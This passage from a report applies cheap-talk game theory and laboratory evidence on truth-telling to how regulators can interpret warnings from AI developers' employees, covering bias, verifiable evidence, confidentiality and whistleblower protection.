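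The regulator wants the action a to match the severity t, and its loss is (a − t)². The employee's loss is (a − t − b)², so the employee always wants an action higher than the regulator's ideal by b. This gap, whose size both sides know, is the employee's bias. It measures a difference in aims, not dishonesty, since an honest engineer who thinks regulators tolerate too much risk also has a positive b. Both sides agree that a worse danger calls for a stronger response, but they disagree about how strong it should be.

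The employee cannot credibly report the exact number. If the regulator took numbers at face value, an employee with a bias of 0.1 who had seen a danger of 0.5 would report 0.6. The regulator could subtract 0.1 from every report, but then the employee would add 0.2. Farrell and Rabin point out that this escalation happens only if messages must have a precise meaning. If the regulator recognises just a few broad messages, the smallest available exaggeration may be too large to tempt the employee.

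Take two messages, "low" and "high", with a cutoff at severity c. On hearing "low", the regulator knows only that t lies between 0 and c, so its best action is the midpoint, c/2. On hearing "high", its best action is (1 + c)/2. An employee who sees a danger exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise people just to one side of it would want to switch. Squared losses are symmetric, so indifference means that the employee's ideal action, c + b, lies halfway between the two actions on offer:

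c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the two actions are 0.15 and 0.65. An employee who sees 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 from both available actions. An employee who sees 0.25 wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15, and so truthfully says "low". One who sees 0.35 wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, and so truthfully says "high". No employee gains by lying, even though every employee wants a stronger response than the regulator would choose with the same information.

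With no message, the regulator would choose 0.5 every time, and its expected squared error would be 1/12, or about 0.083. With the two messages, that error falls to 0.031. The employee's expected loss also falls, from 0.093 to 0.041. It would fall further, to 0.01, if the employee could credibly promise always to report the exact number, but the regulator has no reason to trust such a promise.

The same reasoning gives the largest number of messages that can work. At each cutoff the employee must be indifferent between the messages on either side, and a little algebra shows that each interval must then be wider than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the lowest has width d, their widths add up to Nd + 2N(N − 1)b. This total has to equal 1, and d has to be positive, so N messages are possible only if

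2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so two is the limit. The table shows how quickly the maximum number of messages falls as bias grows.

| Bias, b | Most messages possible | Width of the mildest message | Width of the most alarming message | Regulator's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.016 |
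| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | – | 1.00 | 0.083 |

Communication stops at a bias of 0.25, where the cutoff reaches zero. Beyond this point, even an employee who knows the model is harmless would rather raise the alarm than get no response, so the regulator learns nothing about the model from an alarm.

Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this form of intervals under much more general assumptions about what the two sides want. (Their proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired without changing the theorem.)

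### Alarms, reassurances and shares

When the employee leans towards caution, alarms are vaguer than reassurances. In the example with b = 0.1, "low" covers less than a third of the scale and "high" covers the rest. This vagueness keeps the employee honest, because a precise message for moderate dangers would tempt employees who had seen something milder to exaggerate, whereas the broad alarm produces a response of 0.65, which is more than they want. A lecture on the model from MIT OpenCourseWare similarly explains that if the two intervals were the same width, an employee at the midpoint of the scale would always choose "high".

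The drawback is that the regulator responds too weakly to the worst dangers. An employee who has seen a danger of 0.95 gets the same response, 0.65, as one who has seen a danger of 0.35. Stronger wording will not help, because the second employee could use it too.

Now suppose the employee owns shares that would lose value if the regulator acted, and so wants an action 0.1 lower than the regulator's ideal. The cutoff moves to 0.7, and the two actions become 0.35 and 0.85. Reassurances are now vague, but an alarm is fairly precise because it comes from someone who would have preferred to play down the danger. A regulator should therefore take a warning more seriously if it knows that the sender has a large unvested shareholding. An anonymous report normally hides the shareholding, although a channel could let the sender prove it to an intermediary.

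Many AI employees have both biases, since they own shares in the developer and also fear AI more than most officials do. The two may roughly cancel out, but a regulator cannot count on it. Uncertainty about bias doesn't necessarily ruin communication. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the receiver does not know whether the sender is biased. In some of its equilibria, senders whose aims match the receiver's can reveal low values exactly. If the same holds for AI employees, unbiased ones could give precise reassurances, but alarms would still be vague. This is of limited help to regulators, who mostly need alarms.

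### Why nobody has to listen

Every cheap-talk game also has what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which messages convey nothing. If officials ignore tips, an employee has no reason to write them carefully, and if the tips are uninformative as a result, officials are right to ignore them. This can occur even when the employee and the regulator want the same thing.

Farrell and Rabin think it absurd to expect babbling between people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. They argue that listeners normally start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Sobel's lecture slides, *Cheap Talk* (2007), give a more formal reason for optimism, a test of whether an equilibrium is plausible. An equilibrium fails if the sender with the lowest value would rather reveal that value than stay in the equilibrium. When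 b = 0.1, an employee who knows that the model is harmless would like an action of 0.1. Babbling produces 0.5, and the truth would produce 0, which is much closer. This employee would look for some way to be understood, so babbling fails the test. The two-message equilibrium passes because it gives this employee an action of 0.15, which is closer still.

But a new disclosure channel may lack the shared language that Farrell and Rabin assume. An engineer who writes "high severity" may be using a developer's internal scale that the official has never seen. Staff may also have heard that nobody reads the inbox. OpenAI's email about the Australian breach went unread for almost 36 hours. If careful people reasonably stop writing because they expect to be ignored, officials will see mainly grievances and reasonably conclude that the inbox deserves little attention, and neither side could fix this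 alone.

A regulator therefore has to set expectations about what reports mean, as well as provide a way to send them. It could publish a definition of each grade of severity, with examples, and explain how it will respond to each. It should use few grades. In the example above, only two messages can carry meaning, so a scale from 1 to 10 would be pointless. The grades should also match how officials will actually respond, because employees will learn to pick a grade for the response it gets, regardless of its label.

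### Making it costly to lie

Cheap talk is an extreme case, since most people who lie to a regulator take some risk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a cost that rises as the message gets further from the truth. This cost can represent the chance that an investigation exposes the lie, the work of faking evidence, or discomfort with lying.

In the equilibria Kartik studied, people with low values reveal them and people with high values bunch together at the top of the scale. Nearly everyone exaggerates, but the receiver expects this and discounts every claim, so the exaggeration does not mislead the receiver on average. An honest person, however, will seem to have less to report than they do. The worse the consequences of lying for the sender, the closer messages come to the truth. When the consequences are negligible, most senders bunch together in greatly inflated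 claims.

A scrupulous engineer who rates a danger 6 out of 10 could thus lose out to colleagues who rate the same danger an 8. Asking for facts that an investigator can later check should reduce this problem by making exaggeration riskier, whereas asking only for an overall rating makes exaggeration safer and should worsen it.

Penalties for false reports would also discourage lying, but they can easily punish honest employees. In the two-state example, the regulator wants to hear from anyone who puts the chance of danger above 25%. If an employee correctly estimates it at 30% and reports danger, the report will be false seven times out of ten. Penalizing all false reports would silence this employee, while penalizing only those the sender knew were false would not. The "reasonable belief" tests in most whistleblower laws draw roughly this distinction.

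### Evidence, and knowing that it exists

Evidence can remove the limit. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied senders who can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it, and found that information then tends to come out through a process called unravelling.

Suppose a test result is graded from 1 (harmless) to 4 (severe), and each grade is equally likely. The regulator knows that an employee holds the result, and the employee wants the strongest possible response. If employees stayed silent whatever the grade, the regulator would assume the average, 2.5. An employee with a 4 gets a stronger response by showing it. Silence then implies a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so an employee with a 3 shows it as well. That lowers the average for silence to 1.5, so an employee with a 2 shows it too. Only an employee with a 1 stays silent, so the regulator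 can infer the grade.

Sobel applies this to the model with degrees of danger. If employees can prove that the danger is at least as severe as they say, the only equilibrium is for them to reveal everything. Proof that it is no more severe than they say does not help in the same way, because a cautious employee rarely wants to rule out a more severe danger. Proof therefore matters most to the employees who do worst under cheap talk. For example, an employee who saw a danger of 0.95 gets a response of 0.95 with a log to show, instead of 0.65.

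Developers normally want a weak response, so unravelling runs in the other direction for them. They should be eager to show good results, and a regulator could assume the worst about anything they hold back. But this works only if the regulator knows that a result exists. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer ran the test. Silence may then mean that the developer has no result to show. In equilibrium, the developer shows a 1 or a 2 and hides a 3 or a 4, and the regulator's best estimate on hearing nothing is about 2.8. The regulator therefore treats a developer with the most severe result as if its model were only a little worse than average.

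An insider can change this without handing over a document. It may be enough to say that the developer ran the test in March and to name the folder that contains the result. This message is still cheap talk when it arrives, but a regulator that can demand records can soon check it. Once the regulator knows that the result exists, the lack of a result can no longer explain the developer's silence. If the developer refuses to produce the file, the regulator can assume that the result is a 4.

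This looks like the most useful kind of report for the evaluator who notices that a developer's safety summary leaves out a cyberattack test. The evaluator doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous or copy confidential files, and officials can act without first judging the science. However, the regulator needs the power to demand records and the staff to read them, and this kind of report helps little with judgements that records can't settle.

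### Asking for comparisons

For those judgements, a regulator can sometimes learn more by asking an insider to compare dangers than by asking how serious each one is. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, shows that an expert who wants the same thing whatever the truth can still make credible comparisons. Consider an employee who wants the regulator to scrutinise the developer as heavily as possible and doesn't mind where it starts. This employee will always say that the model's hacking ability is very dangerous, and will say the same about its knowledge of biological weapons. But if the regulator asks which is worse, the employee has no reason to lie, because making one danger look worse makes the other look milder.

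A form could therefore have staff rank their concerns as well as rate them. Officials could use the ranking to decide where to look first, though not whether to investigate. The ranking would lose its value if the employee had a private reason to direct attention to one team, such as a feud with its manager.

Follow-up conversations may also help. Blume and colleagues describe a result by Krishna and Morgan in which an exchange of messages, followed by a further report, almost always allows better communication than a single report. The gain depends on a random element in the first exchange that determines whether the conversation continues, so the result is weak support for the two-way inboxes some regulators offer. A simpler advantage of these inboxes is that officials can ask for details they can check.

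Blume and colleagues find that a channel that sometimes scrambles messages can convey more than a perfect one. They trace the idea to an example by Roger Myerson, in which a sender uses a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. If no pigeon comes, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. The receiver therefore learns less from silence, and a sender who would otherwise have refused to communicate becomes willing to. Garbling, the deliberate use of randomness to hide a source, relies on a similar ambiguity.

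### Who else is listening

A report to a regulator may also reach the employer. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) examines when listeners can believe a speaker in private, in public, or both. In the model, the speaker knows which of two states is true, and two listeners each choose an action. The speaker's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from the two listeners' actions.

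The table applies this to two invented employees. Each number shows how much better off the employee is if the listener believes the truth instead of the opposite. The listener can believe an employee only if the number is positive both when the model is dangerous and when it is safe.

| Employee | The truth | Regulator believes it | Employer believes it | Both believe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a harsh employer | Dangerous | +3 | −5 | −2 |
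| | Safe | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Alarmist, with a milder employer | Dangerous | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| | Safe | −1 | +2 | +1 |

The careful employee will tell the regulator the truth in private. In public, the employee would lose more from the employer's reaction to a warning than they would gain from an investigation, so they say the model is safe whether or not it is, and the regulator learns nothing. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion and compare it to a letter of recommendation, which may be less honest if its subject will read it.

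The alarmist is the opposite case. This employee would privately tell the regulator that a safe model is dangerous and privately tell the employer that a dangerous model is safe, so neither could believe a private message. When both hear the same message, the two incentives to lie offset each other, and the employee does best by telling the truth whether the model is safe or dangerous. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

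Confidentiality therefore lets careful people speak, but it also removes a check on people who would exaggerate if no one but the regulator could hear them. At AI developers, the benefit probably outweighs the drawback, because an employer can harm an employee far more than the employee stands to gain from an investigation. A regulator could also deter some exaggeration by having the insider's account checked by someone whose good opinion the insider values, such as an independent expert bound to secrecy.

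Farrell and Gibbons proved that a speaker who would be honest with each listener separately would also be honest with both together. The result depends on there being only two states. In a master's thesis, McLean (2008) extended the model to three states and found cases where private messages are informative but no public message is credible. Privacy also has to hold in practice, because if the employer can work out from the regulator's behaviour that someone reported, the careful employee again faces the situation in the last column of the table.

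### How well the models fit insiders

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the employee always sends a message and faces no penalty for doing so. Real insiders can stay silent, and fear of retaliation often gives them a reason to. Suppose instead that the employee chooses between silence and a single alarm, and that raising the alarm carries a penalty k, measured in the same units as the squared losses. Silence now acts as the "low" message. Solving for the point of indifference as before gives a cutoff of ½ − 2b + 2k.

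A small cost of sending a message can improve communication. With a bias of 0.1, a cost of 0.1 moves the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.5, and the regulator's expected squared error falls from 0.031 to 0.021, because the employee no longer raises the alarm about minor dangers. At a cost of 0.3, the employee reports only dangers above 0.9 and the error rises to 0.061, and at 0.35 the employee reports nothing. When the bias is above 0.25, free messages convey nothing, but a cost can restore communication.

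The cost of reporting also affects who reports. An employee with no bias stops reporting once the cost reaches 0.25, while one with a bias of 0.1 continues until it reaches 0.35. Retaliation would therefore first silence the people whose views are closest to the regulator's, leaving those who most want it to intervene. An office that received only a few reports, all from people with strong opinions about AI risk, might conclude that insiders are extreme, when the more moderate ones had decided that reporting was not worth it. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, which deals with rival parties who can disclose facts selectively, reaches the compatible conclusion that such parties typically never reveal everything when reporting is costly.

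Insiders can make themselves more persuasive by voluntarily accepting a large loss. When Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement and risked most of his family's wealth, he gave outsiders a reason to think him sincere that no anonymous form could provide. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, discusses work by Austen-Smith and Banks in which senders can visibly impose losses on themselves, which economists call burning money. If the possible losses are large enough, equilibria exist in which the sender reveals everything. Kartik proved that as the amount a sender can burn shrinks to zero, the possible outcomes return to those of ordinary cheap talk. Protecting insiders will therefore remove some of this proof of sincerity. Keeping retaliation for that reason would be perverse, because it also harms honest reporters, and checkable details can provide the same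 assurance with less harm.

Silence is also harder to interpret in practice than in the model. Thousands of people work at the large developers, and most know nothing about any given test. A regulator that hears nothing can't tell whether the staff who do know are reassured, frightened or unaware that the channel exists.

Insiders are often unsure how severe a risk is. With squared losses, an employee's uncertainty adds to the regulator's error. If the employee's estimate of severity is typically off by 0.2, this adds 0.04, which is more than the entire error of 0.031 in the example with a bias of 0.1. For new kinds of AI risk, honest mistakes may therefore be a bigger problem than exaggeration. An official who receives a vague report also cannot tell whether the sender is being vague strategically or doesn't know more. Asking separately what the insider saw and what they infer from it would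 help, since other experts can reconsider the inference.

Danger also can't really be reduced to a single number. Officials have to decide what to do about a system they barely understand, and may rely on the insider to tell them which remedies would work. *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) studies advice in settings with many possible actions and much that is unknown. It finds an equilibrium in which the outcome is exactly what the expert would have chosen with full authority to decide. The advice is useful, but the decision fully reflects the expert's bias. Regulators with few technical staff should probably worry about this at least as much as about ignoring good tips.

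The models also assume that people lie whenever it benefits them. Farrell and Rabin admit that real people seem to lie less than this, and to question each other's statements less. Kartik notes that senders in experiments often convey more information than cheap-talk theory allows. The limits above may therefore understate what an honest engineer can communicate, although an official who expects honesty is also easier for a dishonest engineer to fool.

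## How truthful are people in cheap-talk experiments?

In laboratory games, people reveal more than cheap-talk theory predicts, and listeners often trust them more than they should. But the theory is right that messages become less informative as the two sides' interests diverge. Most of the evidence comes from students playing for a few dollars, so it is a better guide to the direction of these effects among AI developers' staff than to their size.

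### The standard game

In a typical version, a computer draws one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and shows it to one subject, the sender. The sender then tells a second subject, the receiver, what the number is. The message is free and need not be true. The receiver, who has not seen the number, chooses an action from 1 to 9, and the experimenter pays both of them in points:

- Receiver's points: 110 − 10 × |s − a|^1.4
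- Sender's points: 110 − 10 × |s + d − a|^1.4

Here s is the number, a is the action and d is the gap between the two subjects' aims. With a gap of 4 and a true number of 5, the receiver does best by choosing 5, but the sender wants 9. If the receiver chooses 5, the receiver gets 110 points and the sender about 40. If the receiver chooses 9, the receiver gets about 40 and the sender 110. The sender is like an employee who always wants a stronger response than the regulator would choose.

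Both subjects know the formulas, and the experimenter can change d. Nobody can do this with real employees, whose bias is hidden. Dividing d by ten puts it roughly on the scale of the bias b in Crawford and Sobel's model, where communication stops at 0.25, so in this game it should stop once d exceeds 2.5.

*An experimental study of strategic information transmission* (Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, 1995) was the first direct test, with four possible numbers and four actions. As senders' and receivers' preferences diverged, messages became less informative and receivers matched the true number less often. The decline in matching was weak between neighbouring levels of conflict and clearer between distant ones. Receivers were often indifferent between two actions, which made it hard to tell one equilibrium from another.

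The version with five numbers comes from Cai and Wang's 2003 working paper, *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, which they published in 2006. They ran their three main sessions with 92 subjects, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. Roles changed at random, and no two subjects met more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

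The table gives the correlations they predicted from the most informative equilibrium, then those they observed. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities move together perfectly, and 0 means that one does not help predict the other.

| Gap, d | Number and message: predicted / observed | Message and action: predicted / observed | Number and action: predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
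| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.21 |

All three observed correlations fall as the gap grows. But at a gap of 4, messages that should have been worthless still carried information, and receivers still acted on them. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar excess communication among subjects in Taiwan.

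### Who gains from the extra information?

The extra information did not necessarily lead to better decisions. At gaps of 1.2 and 2, receivers' actions tracked the true number slightly less well than predicted, although the difference at 1.2 could easily be chance. Senders had different habits, and a receiver who met each sender only once could not know whether a "7" came from someone reporting a true 7 or from someone who had added the gap of 4 to a 3.

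At a gap of 4, senders said "9" in 332 of 580 rounds. Receivers discounted these claims, but usually by too little:

| Message | Average true number | Receivers' average action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Because of this mistake, receivers earned an average of 66 points a round, when they could have earned about 72 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Senders earned 37 points instead of the predicted 29. At a gap of 2, by contrast, receivers earned 84 points, far more than they would have by ignoring the messages.

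Cai and Wang also calculated how many points a receiver could have expected to earn against the senders in one session with a gap of 4. The receiver would have earned 58 by believing every message, 72 by ignoring them all, and 77 by discounting each one by the right amount. Even very biased senders were therefore worth listening to, but only for a receiver who knew how much they exaggerated. A regulator could try to learn this by comparing what each sender claimed with how the report turned out.

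In *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, Li and Peeters had the sender play a firm that gains by understating demand to two potential competitors. The messages were partly truthful and the competitors noticed this, but market entry was no more efficient than it could have been without messages.

### Honesty, or lies that are easy to decode

A false message can still be informative. Suppose a sender with a gap of 4 always names the action they want, up to the maximum of 9. They say "5" when the number is 1, "7" when it is 3, and "9" for anything higher. They lie about every number except 9, but a receiver who knows this habit can work out the two lowest numbers exactly. In Cai and Wang's data, when senders said "5", the true number was most often 1.

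They attribute much of the excess communication to limited strategic reasoning. In this account, the simplest senders tell the truth and the simplest receivers believe them. Senders one step up expect to be believed, so they add the gap. Receivers one step up expect this and subtract the gap. Senders at the next step always say "9", and receivers at that step ignore the message.

To test the account, Cai and Wang classified 32 subjects who had played 31 rounds at a gap of 4, assigning each to a type if it fitted at least 60% of their choices. As senders, only two usually told the truth. Eight usually added the gap to the true number, ten usually said "9" whatever the number, and four usually sent roughly the messages that earned the most given how receivers actually behaved. The other eight fitted no type. The two truth-tellers were also two of the three subjects who usually believed the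 messages they received.

A dislike of lying could produce a similar pattern, because listeners in Kartik's model of lying aversion can also see through much of the exaggeration. Simple error is another possible explanation. Cai and Wang fitted a model in which people correctly predict how others behave but sometimes choose badly themselves. In the session with 32 subjects, it gave a correlation of 0.33 between number and message, compared with the observed 0.38. The model based on reasoning types gave 0.39, but only after they assumed that unclassified subjects chose at random half the time. The types model also predicted senders' earnings much more accurately. Neither result rules out a dislike of lying, because the game can't separate a sender's conscience from the sender's guesses about the receiver.

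Games without a strategic listener can separate the two. In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond collected 429 experimental treatments from 90 papers, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. Participants privately roll a die or flip a coin and report the result, and the researcher pays them according to their report. Nobody can catch an individual liar, but the researcher can compare a group's reports with what chance would produce.

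On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If they were paid one dollar per point for the die roll they reported, they would average $3.50 by reporting honestly and $6 by always reporting a six. Giving up three-quarters of the difference would leave them with an average of about $4.10. The result held even when experimenters raised the payments 500-fold.

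Limited strategic reasoning cannot explain this, because there is no listener to outguess and the profitable lie is obvious. Abeler and colleagues concluded from further experiments that people have two main motives, a desire to be honest and a desire to be seen as honest. An anonymous channel might weaken the second motive, since nobody can attach a reputation to an unsigned report, but it would not affect the first. A confidential channel preserves some of both.

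People's willingness to lie also depends on how much the lie harms others. A survey of communication experiments by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) traces the literature on lying to the economist Uri Gneezy. In his 2005 experiments, a sender could gain by misleading a receiver about which of two options paid the receiver more. Senders were less willing to lie for the same gain when the lie would cost the receiver more. Poor reasoning about their own payoff does not easily explain this, because that payoff had not changed.

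The third explanation is habit. People usually tell the truth in daily life and may do the same in the laboratory. If so, their truthfulness should fade as they learn the game. The evidence is mixed. Cai and Wang found no movement towards the predicted equilibrium over 31 rounds. They contrast this with an experiment by Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle, in which senders became more guarded and receivers less gullible. Subjects in that experiment played 60 rounds, met the same partners repeatedly and saw how others had played. Experience may therefore change behaviour only when subjects get good feedback.

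Some people clearly dislike lying, and in games with a listener, limited reasoning probably also contributes to truthfulness. How much each contributes seems to depend on the game. *The truth about lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combined 565 experiments, including sender-receiver games and die rolls. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*, Hertwig concluded that predictions of dishonesty have to account for the situation and its temptations. Officials can't use any single rate of truthfulness from these studies to decide what share of insiders' reports to believe.

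### When people want the same thing

Sincere people can also fail to make themselves understood. Blume, Lai and Lim describe an experiment in which senders and receivers had identical interests but only two messages, A and B, with no agreed meaning. In the first round, 48% of pairs communicated successfully, about what guessing would produce. By the twentieth round, 95% did. Subjects could see which messages earlier senders had used and what they had meant. Pairs improved much less when the experimenters withheld this history.

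Even when people use real words, listeners may not understand what they mean. In a study by Weber and Camerer, pairs described pictures of offices to each other and soon invented shorthand. One pair called a picture "Uday Rao" because a man in it looked like their professor. When the experimenters merged pairs, the newcomers did not understand these names, and the merged groups never regained their earlier speed. An official reading a developer's internal risk ratings has the same difficulty as the newcomers.

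Conversation seems to help. Krauss and Weinheimer found that speakers settled on shorter descriptions of unfamiliar figures when the listener could talk back. None of these subjects had a reason to deceive, so the finding supports two-way inboxes for reasons unrelated to catching liars. Anonymised examples from past reports could also give new reporters the kind of history that helped subjects agree on A and B.

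### One audience or two

Farrell and Gibbons showed in theory that a second listener can make a speaker more or less honest. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov 2010, published 2014) tested this with 48 Princeton students. The sender saw the result of a coin toss and reported heads or tails. Each receiver then chose between two actions, and the payoffs determined whether the sender wanted that receiver to choose correctly.

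In games with one receiver, senders told the truth 97% of the time when their interests did not conflict with the receiver's, and 60% of the time when they did. If messages were uninformative, 50% would be expected to be true. Receivers followed 69% of messages in the games with conflict. Much of the truth-telling above 50% came from the 10% of subjects who told the truth at least 80% of the time even when it was against their interest. Three-quarters of subjects behaved broadly as the theory predicts.

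The case that Farrell and Gibbons call subversion is the closest to a leaky disclosure channel. The sender earned 10 points if a friendly receiver chose correctly and 15 if a hostile one chose wrongly. When only the friendly receiver was listening, 97% of messages were true and the receiver followed 97% of them. When both heard the same message, 80% were still true, but the friendly receiver followed only 22%. The choices of someone who ignored the messages would have matched about half of them by chance, so most of these receivers must have assumed that the sender was lying, though they would have done better to believe the messages.

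If these findings carry over, some insiders will be less truthful when their employer might be listening, and officials may also stop believing the many who are honest. Regulators therefore have a reason to keep reports confidential beyond protecting the people who send them. The size of the drop in trust is somewhat uncertain, because Battaglini and Makarov found that receivers struggled with the two-listener games and made fewer mistakes as they gained experience.

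Adding a second listener made senders more honest in the mutual discipline case, where the sender wanted to push each receiver towards a different fixed action. Senders told the truth 43% of the time in one private game and 63% in the other, but 94% of the time when they had to send both receivers the same message. This supports the view that confidentiality has a drawback when people would tell each listener a different story, though it doesn't show how common such people are at AI developers.

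In another game, the sender had more to gain from helping the friendly receiver than from misleading the hostile one, and 92% of the public messages were true. The hostile receiver followed only 17% of them. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that the hostile receivers considered only their own conflict with the sender and overlooked the friendly receiver. An official could make the same mistake with a disgruntled engineer by noticing the grudge and forgetting that colleagues will also read the complaint and know whether it is true.

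### From students to AI staff

The finding most likely to carry over is that messages become less informative as interests diverge. It appears in all the one-listener designs above, which vary in the number of states and how subjects are paid. A regulator therefore has good reason to ask what an insider stands to gain, even though most people are more honest than pure self-interest would make them.

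It is harder to generalize from the amount of honesty in these experiments. In Cai and Wang's long session, a sender who told the truth earned about 27 points (roughly 55 cents) less per round than one who used the best strategy. The die-roll results suggest that honesty persists at much higher stakes, but even a 500-fold increase from small change leaves the stakes far below the equity Kokotajlo risked.

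The reason for lying may matter more than the amount. Subjects in these games lied to earn money, usually at someone else's expense. An engineer who exaggerates a danger may believe that doing so will protect the public. If people dislike lies mainly when they are selfish or harmful, such an engineer may feel little reluctance, and the laboratory rates would overstate how truthful engineers like this are. The experiments more closely resemble the situation of an employee tempted to play down a danger to protect their shares.

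Many receivers in the laboratory trusted senders too much, even though they knew the senders' payoffs exactly and, in both Cai and Wang's and Battaglini and Makarov's games, learned the truth after every round. An official has to guess at the sender's motives and may never find out whether a report was right, especially if nobody investigates it. To learn how far to discount reports, a regulator would have to investigate some that it was inclined to reject, or it would learn only about those it already believed.

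Senders also had the advantage of normally knowing the true number. Cai and Wang ran one session in which the sender's information was random 10% of the time, and the results barely changed. But those senders faced far less uncertainty than an evaluator predicting whether a safeguard will hold after release.

Subjects had to send a message and faced no punishment for it, like the senders in Crawford and Sobel's model. The truth rates therefore don't show how often people would choose to stay silent, which is the easiest course for an insider who dislikes lying but fears retaliation.

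## Does protecting whistleblowers lead to better detection?

Legislators protect whistleblowers so that more of them will speak up and regulators will catch more misconduct. In the main laboratory test of this idea, more people spoke up, but investigators did not catch a larger share of the misconduct. Protection produced more true reports and many more false ones, and investigators followed up a smaller proportion of the reports.

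Field data can't easily show whether protecting whistleblowers improves detection, because nobody can count the misconduct that stays hidden. In *Whistleblowing*, a survey of the law and the evidence, Bigus and Momsen knew of no work outside experiments on whether legal protection makes people report more. The closest field evidence they cite is a study that found employees filed more workplace safety complaints when unemployment insurance became more generous. People seem to report more when losing a job costs them less, though this does not show whether the extra complaints were valid.

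Protection may not even increase reporting. In one experiment that Bigus and Momsen describe, protection and rewards made American accountants more willing to report fraud internally, but not German ones. In another, graduate students with auditing experience became less willing to report when a hotline's policy vividly described possible retaliation and the protection against it.

### The experiment

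Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, recruited 648 subjects, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg. They played a game with four roles: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor, and a third party who makes no decisions. Each subject played 30 rounds under one of six sets of rules, in a new random group each time. A round had four steps:

1. The employer learns whether the employee's productivity is high or low, then chooses whether to misbehave. Misbehaving earns the employer 50 points and costs the third party 70.
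2. The employee decides whether to ask the prosecutor to investigate. Employees say what they would do in either case, so the experimenters see how each would respond to both good and bad behaviour.
3. The prosecutor sees only whether the employee reported, and decides whether to investigate. An investigation always reveals the truth. If the employer misbehaved, the employer pays a fine of 60 points and the third party gets 20 back.
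4. The employer decides whether to dismiss the employee.

Employees earn 40 points if they keep the job and nothing if they lose it. A high-productivity employee produces 80 points for the employer, a low-productivity one 30, and a replacement 70. Employers therefore gain by dismissing a low-productivity employee, whatever the employee has done, and lose by dismissing a high-productivity one.

Reports in this game were little more than unsupported claims, since the employee could only say yes or no. In the basic comparison, 120 subjects played without protection and another 120 played under a rule that barred employers from dismissing anyone who had reported, truthfully or not. Employers always learned whether their employee had reported.

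Without protection, employers dismissed 30% of the high-productivity employees who reported and 1% of those who stayed silent. Dismissing a high-productivity employee lost the employer 10 points, so these dismissals look like retaliation. Low-productivity employees almost always lost their jobs whether or not they reported, so they risked nothing by reporting. Once protection was available, reporting could save their jobs.

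| | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports |
|---|---|---|
| Real misbehaviour reported by low-productivity employees | 76% | 97% |
| Real misbehaviour reported by high-productivity employees | 64% | 89% |
| Reports by low-productivity employees when there was no misbehaviour | 23% | 81% |
| Reports by high-productivity employees when there was no misbehaviour | 14% | 38% |
| Informativeness (share of reports that were right) | 71% | 58% |
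| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Investigations when nobody had reported | 19% | 18% |
| Misbehaviour that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Responsiveness, which is how much a report raises the chance of an investigation, fell from 74 to 47 percentage points. Protection did not deter employers from misbehaving either. Employers with low-productivity employees misbehaved about as often as before. Those with high-productivity employees misbehaved in 56% of rounds, up from 42%, although this increase was not statistically significant.

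Over 900 rounds in each condition, prosecutors investigated about 330 of 353 reports (93%) without protection and about 440 of 673 (65%) with it. They investigated more reports with protection, but they also left more reported misbehaviour unexamined. The published rates imply that if they had kept investigating 93% of reports, only about 13% of misbehaviour would have gone undetected. They would have had to investigate about 75% of reports to detect the same share of misbehaviour as they did without protection.

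### When is a report worth investigating?

Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underestimate how informative reports are when whistleblowers are protected. This can be checked using the payoffs in their game.

If the employer misbehaved, the prosecutor loses 10 points by investigating and 20 by doing nothing. If the employer behaved well, the prosecutor loses 20 points by investigating and none by doing nothing. Let p be the probability that the employer misbehaved. The prosecutor's expected payoffs are then:

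- Investigating: −10p − 20(1 − p) = 10p − 20
- Doing nothing: −20p

Investigating is better when 10p − 20 is greater than −20p, that is, when p is above two thirds. Mechtenberg and colleagues derive the same condition in general form and assume it holds when they predict that prosecutors will investigate every report.

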